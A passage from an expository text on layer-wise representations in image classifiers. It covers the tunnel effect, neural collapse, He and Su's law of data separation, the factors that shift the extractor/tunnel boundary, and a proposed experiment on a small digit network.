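To test whether the tunnel is task-specific, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each stage. On the first five classes, the extractor from the first stage scored 92.04% with the tunnel from the same stage and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second. The tunnel did not seem to be specific to either set of classes.

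*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun et al., 2024) disputes this. It reports the same swap in a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, 50 at a time. Accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64.04% to 37.64% with 32-pixel images, and from 74.36% to 54.32% with 224-pixel images. The network's later layers had evidently learned something specific to their classes.

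The number of classes may explain part of the disagreement. In another experiment by Masarczyk and colleagues, the first task had more classes than the second. The tunnel from the second task did poorly on the first, perhaps because it had compressed the activity into too few directions.

### Neural collapse

The activity at the end of the tunnel resembles a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They studied three kinds of network on seven image collections and kept training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last hidden layer, they observed four related changes, which they named neural collapse:

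- The patterns for images of the same class become nearly identical.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all images, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

The equal angles follow from simple geometry. Let $u_1, \dots, u_C$ be the averages of $C$ equally large classes, measured from the overall average and scaled to length 1. If they started out equally long, they sum to zero, and if the angle $\theta$ between any two is the same, then

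$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{c} u_c \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so no arrangement can place all the classes farther apart than this. The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten and just over 90° for 1,000. The averages span only $C-1$ directions, which fits the fall in rank that Masarczyk and colleagues measured.

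Neural collapse affects confusion matrices because it erases the similarities between classes. In a fully collapsed layer, the average for 4 is no closer to the average for 9 than to the average for 0, so a similarity-based measure of confusion should be about the same for every pair of digits. Lee found a high index for images of a 4 with 9 as the wrong digit in the first fully connected layer, which is the digit network's last hidden layer. The network had therefore probably not collapsed completely, at least on the images used for the index.

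Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran observe in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that most results on neural collapse concern training images. Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) said they had also seen collapse on test images, but that it developed much more slowly. A layer can therefore sort new images less well than its tight clusters of training images would indicate.

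### Equal progress in every layer

Neural collapse describes the last hidden layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how networks approach it layer by layer. Let $S_w$ be the covariance of the activity patterns around their class averages and $S_b$ the covariance of the class averages themselves. He and Su define the "separation fuzziness" as

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(S_w S_b^{+})$$

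where $S_b^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S_b$, which stands in for the inverse when none exists, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. $D$ is large when classes are spread out relative to the distances between them. In trained networks, it followed approximately

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

with $D_0$ for the raw pixels and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Every layer thus multiplies the fuzziness by about the same factor. In nine fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the correlation between $\log D$ and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In one network with 20 layers, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halved about every three and a half layers.

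He and Su found approximately the same law in two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-13. Because the factor is constant, a large jump where the layer type changes is unlikely. But the law describes training images, and it appears only late in training. In a 20-layer network, it began to emerge after 100 passes through the data. Before that, progress was faster in the early layers than in the later ones.

Equal progress in every layer is compatible with a split into extractor and tunnel, because $D$ can keep shrinking after a probe classifies every image correctly. Part of the boundary between extractor and tunnel therefore comes from measuring probe accuracy, which can't exceed 100%.

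Evidence also suggests that later layers play a different role from earlier ones. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-layer networks without convolutions on CIFAR-10. One was an ordinary fully connected network with ReLUs. The other had ReLUs only in its first three layers, followed by five purely linear layers. In both networks, a linear probe on early layers could already classify nearly all the training images correctly, and the numerical rank rose and then fell. The purely linear layers compressed the classes much as the ReLU layers did.

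Weighted sums can make the patterns within a class more similar without making the classes easier to separate. Suppose class A consists of the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class B of (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The sign of the first value separates the classes. Let each layer keep the first value and halve the second. After two layers, class A consists of (1, 0.25) and (1, −0.25), and the cosine similarity between its two patterns has risen from 0 to 0.88. A linear probe classifies every pattern correctly both before and after the two layers. But with a threshold of 0.65, a library network would store four patterns before the two layers and only two after them. Lee's measures can therefore change across layers that make the classes no easier for a linear classifier to separate.

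Wang and colleagues also proved a version of the law for purely linear networks. Under their assumptions, the spread within classes shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, while a measure of the angles between class averages grows by roughly equal steps. The proof requires that the training images, treated as vectors, be nearly at right angles to each other, and that there be fewer of them than input values per image. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the theorem doesn't cover it. However, they found similar compression in experiments on real photographs.

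### What moves the boundary

Adding layers lengthens the tunnel but does not move the boundary much if the task stays the same. Masarczyk and colleagues varied the depth of their fully connected networks, and on CIFAR-10 the tunnel always began at layer 4. It began at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19.

Width has a smaller and less regular effect. Reducing VGG-19 to a quarter of its normal width moved the boundary from layer 7 to layer 8, so the narrower network needed slightly more depth. ResNet-34 showed no clear trend. Its boundary was at layer 20 at normal width, and at layer 24 at both a quarter of and twice that width. The number of classes sometimes mattered more. On CINIC-10, ResNet-34's boundary came at layer 9 with three or five classes and at layer 17 with all ten. In VGG-19, using fewer classes moved the boundary by only a layer or so.

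Harun and colleagues suspected that small images with few classes had made the tunnel effect look more general than it is. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and tested each layer with probes for eight other image collections. By their definition, the tunnel starts where activity becomes less useful for classes outside the training set. If $a_{\text{best}}$ is the highest probe accuracy on such a collection and $a_{\text{last}}$ the accuracy at the last hidden layer, the share retained is

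$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_{\text{last}}}{a_{\text{best}}}$$

For instance, if a probe recognises 80% of flowers from the best layer and 60% from the last hidden layer, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. This definition can put the boundary at a very different layer from the one given by Masarczyk and colleagues' criterion. In a 17-layer variant of VGG trained on 32-pixel images, the probe for the original classes reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on other image collections fell from layer 9 onwards.

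Convolutional layers can form a tunnel even when no hidden fully connected layer follows them. In this study, Harun and colleagues replaced VGG's hidden fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. An 11-layer variant still had a tunnel in layers 7 to 10, all of which are convolutional.

The same study compared matched networks to find out what weakens or strengthens the tunnel:

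| Comparison | Retained in the first case (%) | Retained in the second case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without and with randomly cropped and flipped training images | 64.26 | 78.41 |
| Pooling in all five VGG stages, and in only the last three | 64.85 | 84.40 |
| VGG variant with 11 layers, and with 17 | 89.19 | 69.41 |
| 17-layer VGG variant with 3 × 3 first filters, and ResNet-18 with 7 × 7 ones | 76.74 | 66.66 |

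The last comparison is weaker than the others because the two networks differ in more than the size of their first filters.

The number of classes mattered more than the number of images. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding more images per class had a fairly small effect. The evidence is mixed for image resolution, which Harun and colleagues also stress. The share retained did not differ significantly between 32-pixel and 64-pixel images, and the effect was small even at 224 pixels. The effect of resolution was large only on a measure that also rises when the network becomes more accurate overall.

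Of the 64 networks, 39 had a strong tunnel, 13 a medium one, eight a weak one and four practically none. In the main experiments, whether a network was a CNN or a vision transformer made less difference than any other factor. Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, four of them vision transformers. Only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and both were weak. Harun and colleagues concluded that with sufficiently varied training images, the extractor takes up the entire network.

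Alain and Bengio's results for ResNet-50 are consistent with this, since their probes passed the 95% mark only in the last three of its 16 blocks. So the second half of a deep CNN doesn't always just sort finished features. But the results don't show that the work divides by layer type either, because ResNet-50 keeps improving its features to the end without any hidden fully connected layers.

Adding fully connected layers can still change what the convolutional layers do. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with one to five extra fully connected layers before the output layer, then removed these layers and trained a probe to classify CIFAR-10 from the remaining network's features. The more extra layers a network had been trained with, the less its convolutional part had compressed the CIFAR-100 classes, and the better the probe performed on CIFAR-10. Compression had apparently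 shifted into the added layers. This gives the standard account some support, since fully connected layers at the end of a CNN can take over sorting that convolutional layers would otherwise do.

### Type-based labels in shallow networks

Tunnels appear in networks with more layers than their task needs, and the digit network may have none to spare. It has only four layers with weights, and He and Su found that six layers separated MNIST digits best, compared with ten for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. *How deep is deep enough?* recommends choosing a network's depth from the curve of class separation over its layers. On MNIST, that curve improves steadily and gives no sign of spare layers.

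Each layer in a shallow network also has to reduce $D$ by more. With equal reductions at every layer, bringing $D$ down to a hundredth of its starting value takes a factor of 0.785 per layer in a 19-layer network, but 0.215 in a three-layer one. It is therefore more reasonable to describe a layer by a single role when there are three layers than when there are 19. Any late sorting in the digit network must happen in the fully connected layers, because they come last. The usual labels may therefore be correct for this network even though they fail for VGG-19.

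This defence works only if "sorting" means tightening the clusters. In the digit network, a probe needs about 94.2% accuracy to reach the 95% mark. Alain and Bengio's probes of a similar network were already close to that accuracy at the start of the network, even with random weights, and improved most at the first ReLU. A probe would probably reach the mark in the first convolutional layer, so nearly the whole digit network would count as a tunnel by Masarczyk and colleagues' criterion.

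Even if a layer's role is labelled correctly, the layer's type may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained small CNNs and small fully connected networks to tell aeroplanes from cars. In both kinds of network, layers nearer the output generally separated the two classes better, as we would expect if a layer's position matters more than its type.

The digit network is small enough for a direct test. An experimenter could replace its first fully connected layer with a padded convolutional layer of 888 filters, each 3 × 3, which has almost as many parameters (400,488 instead of 400,500). The new layer's maps would go through global average pooling before the output layer. If $D$ on new images falls by about the same factor in both versions, the third layer sorts because of its position. If it falls much further in the fully connected version, layer type also matters, at least in a network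 this shallow.
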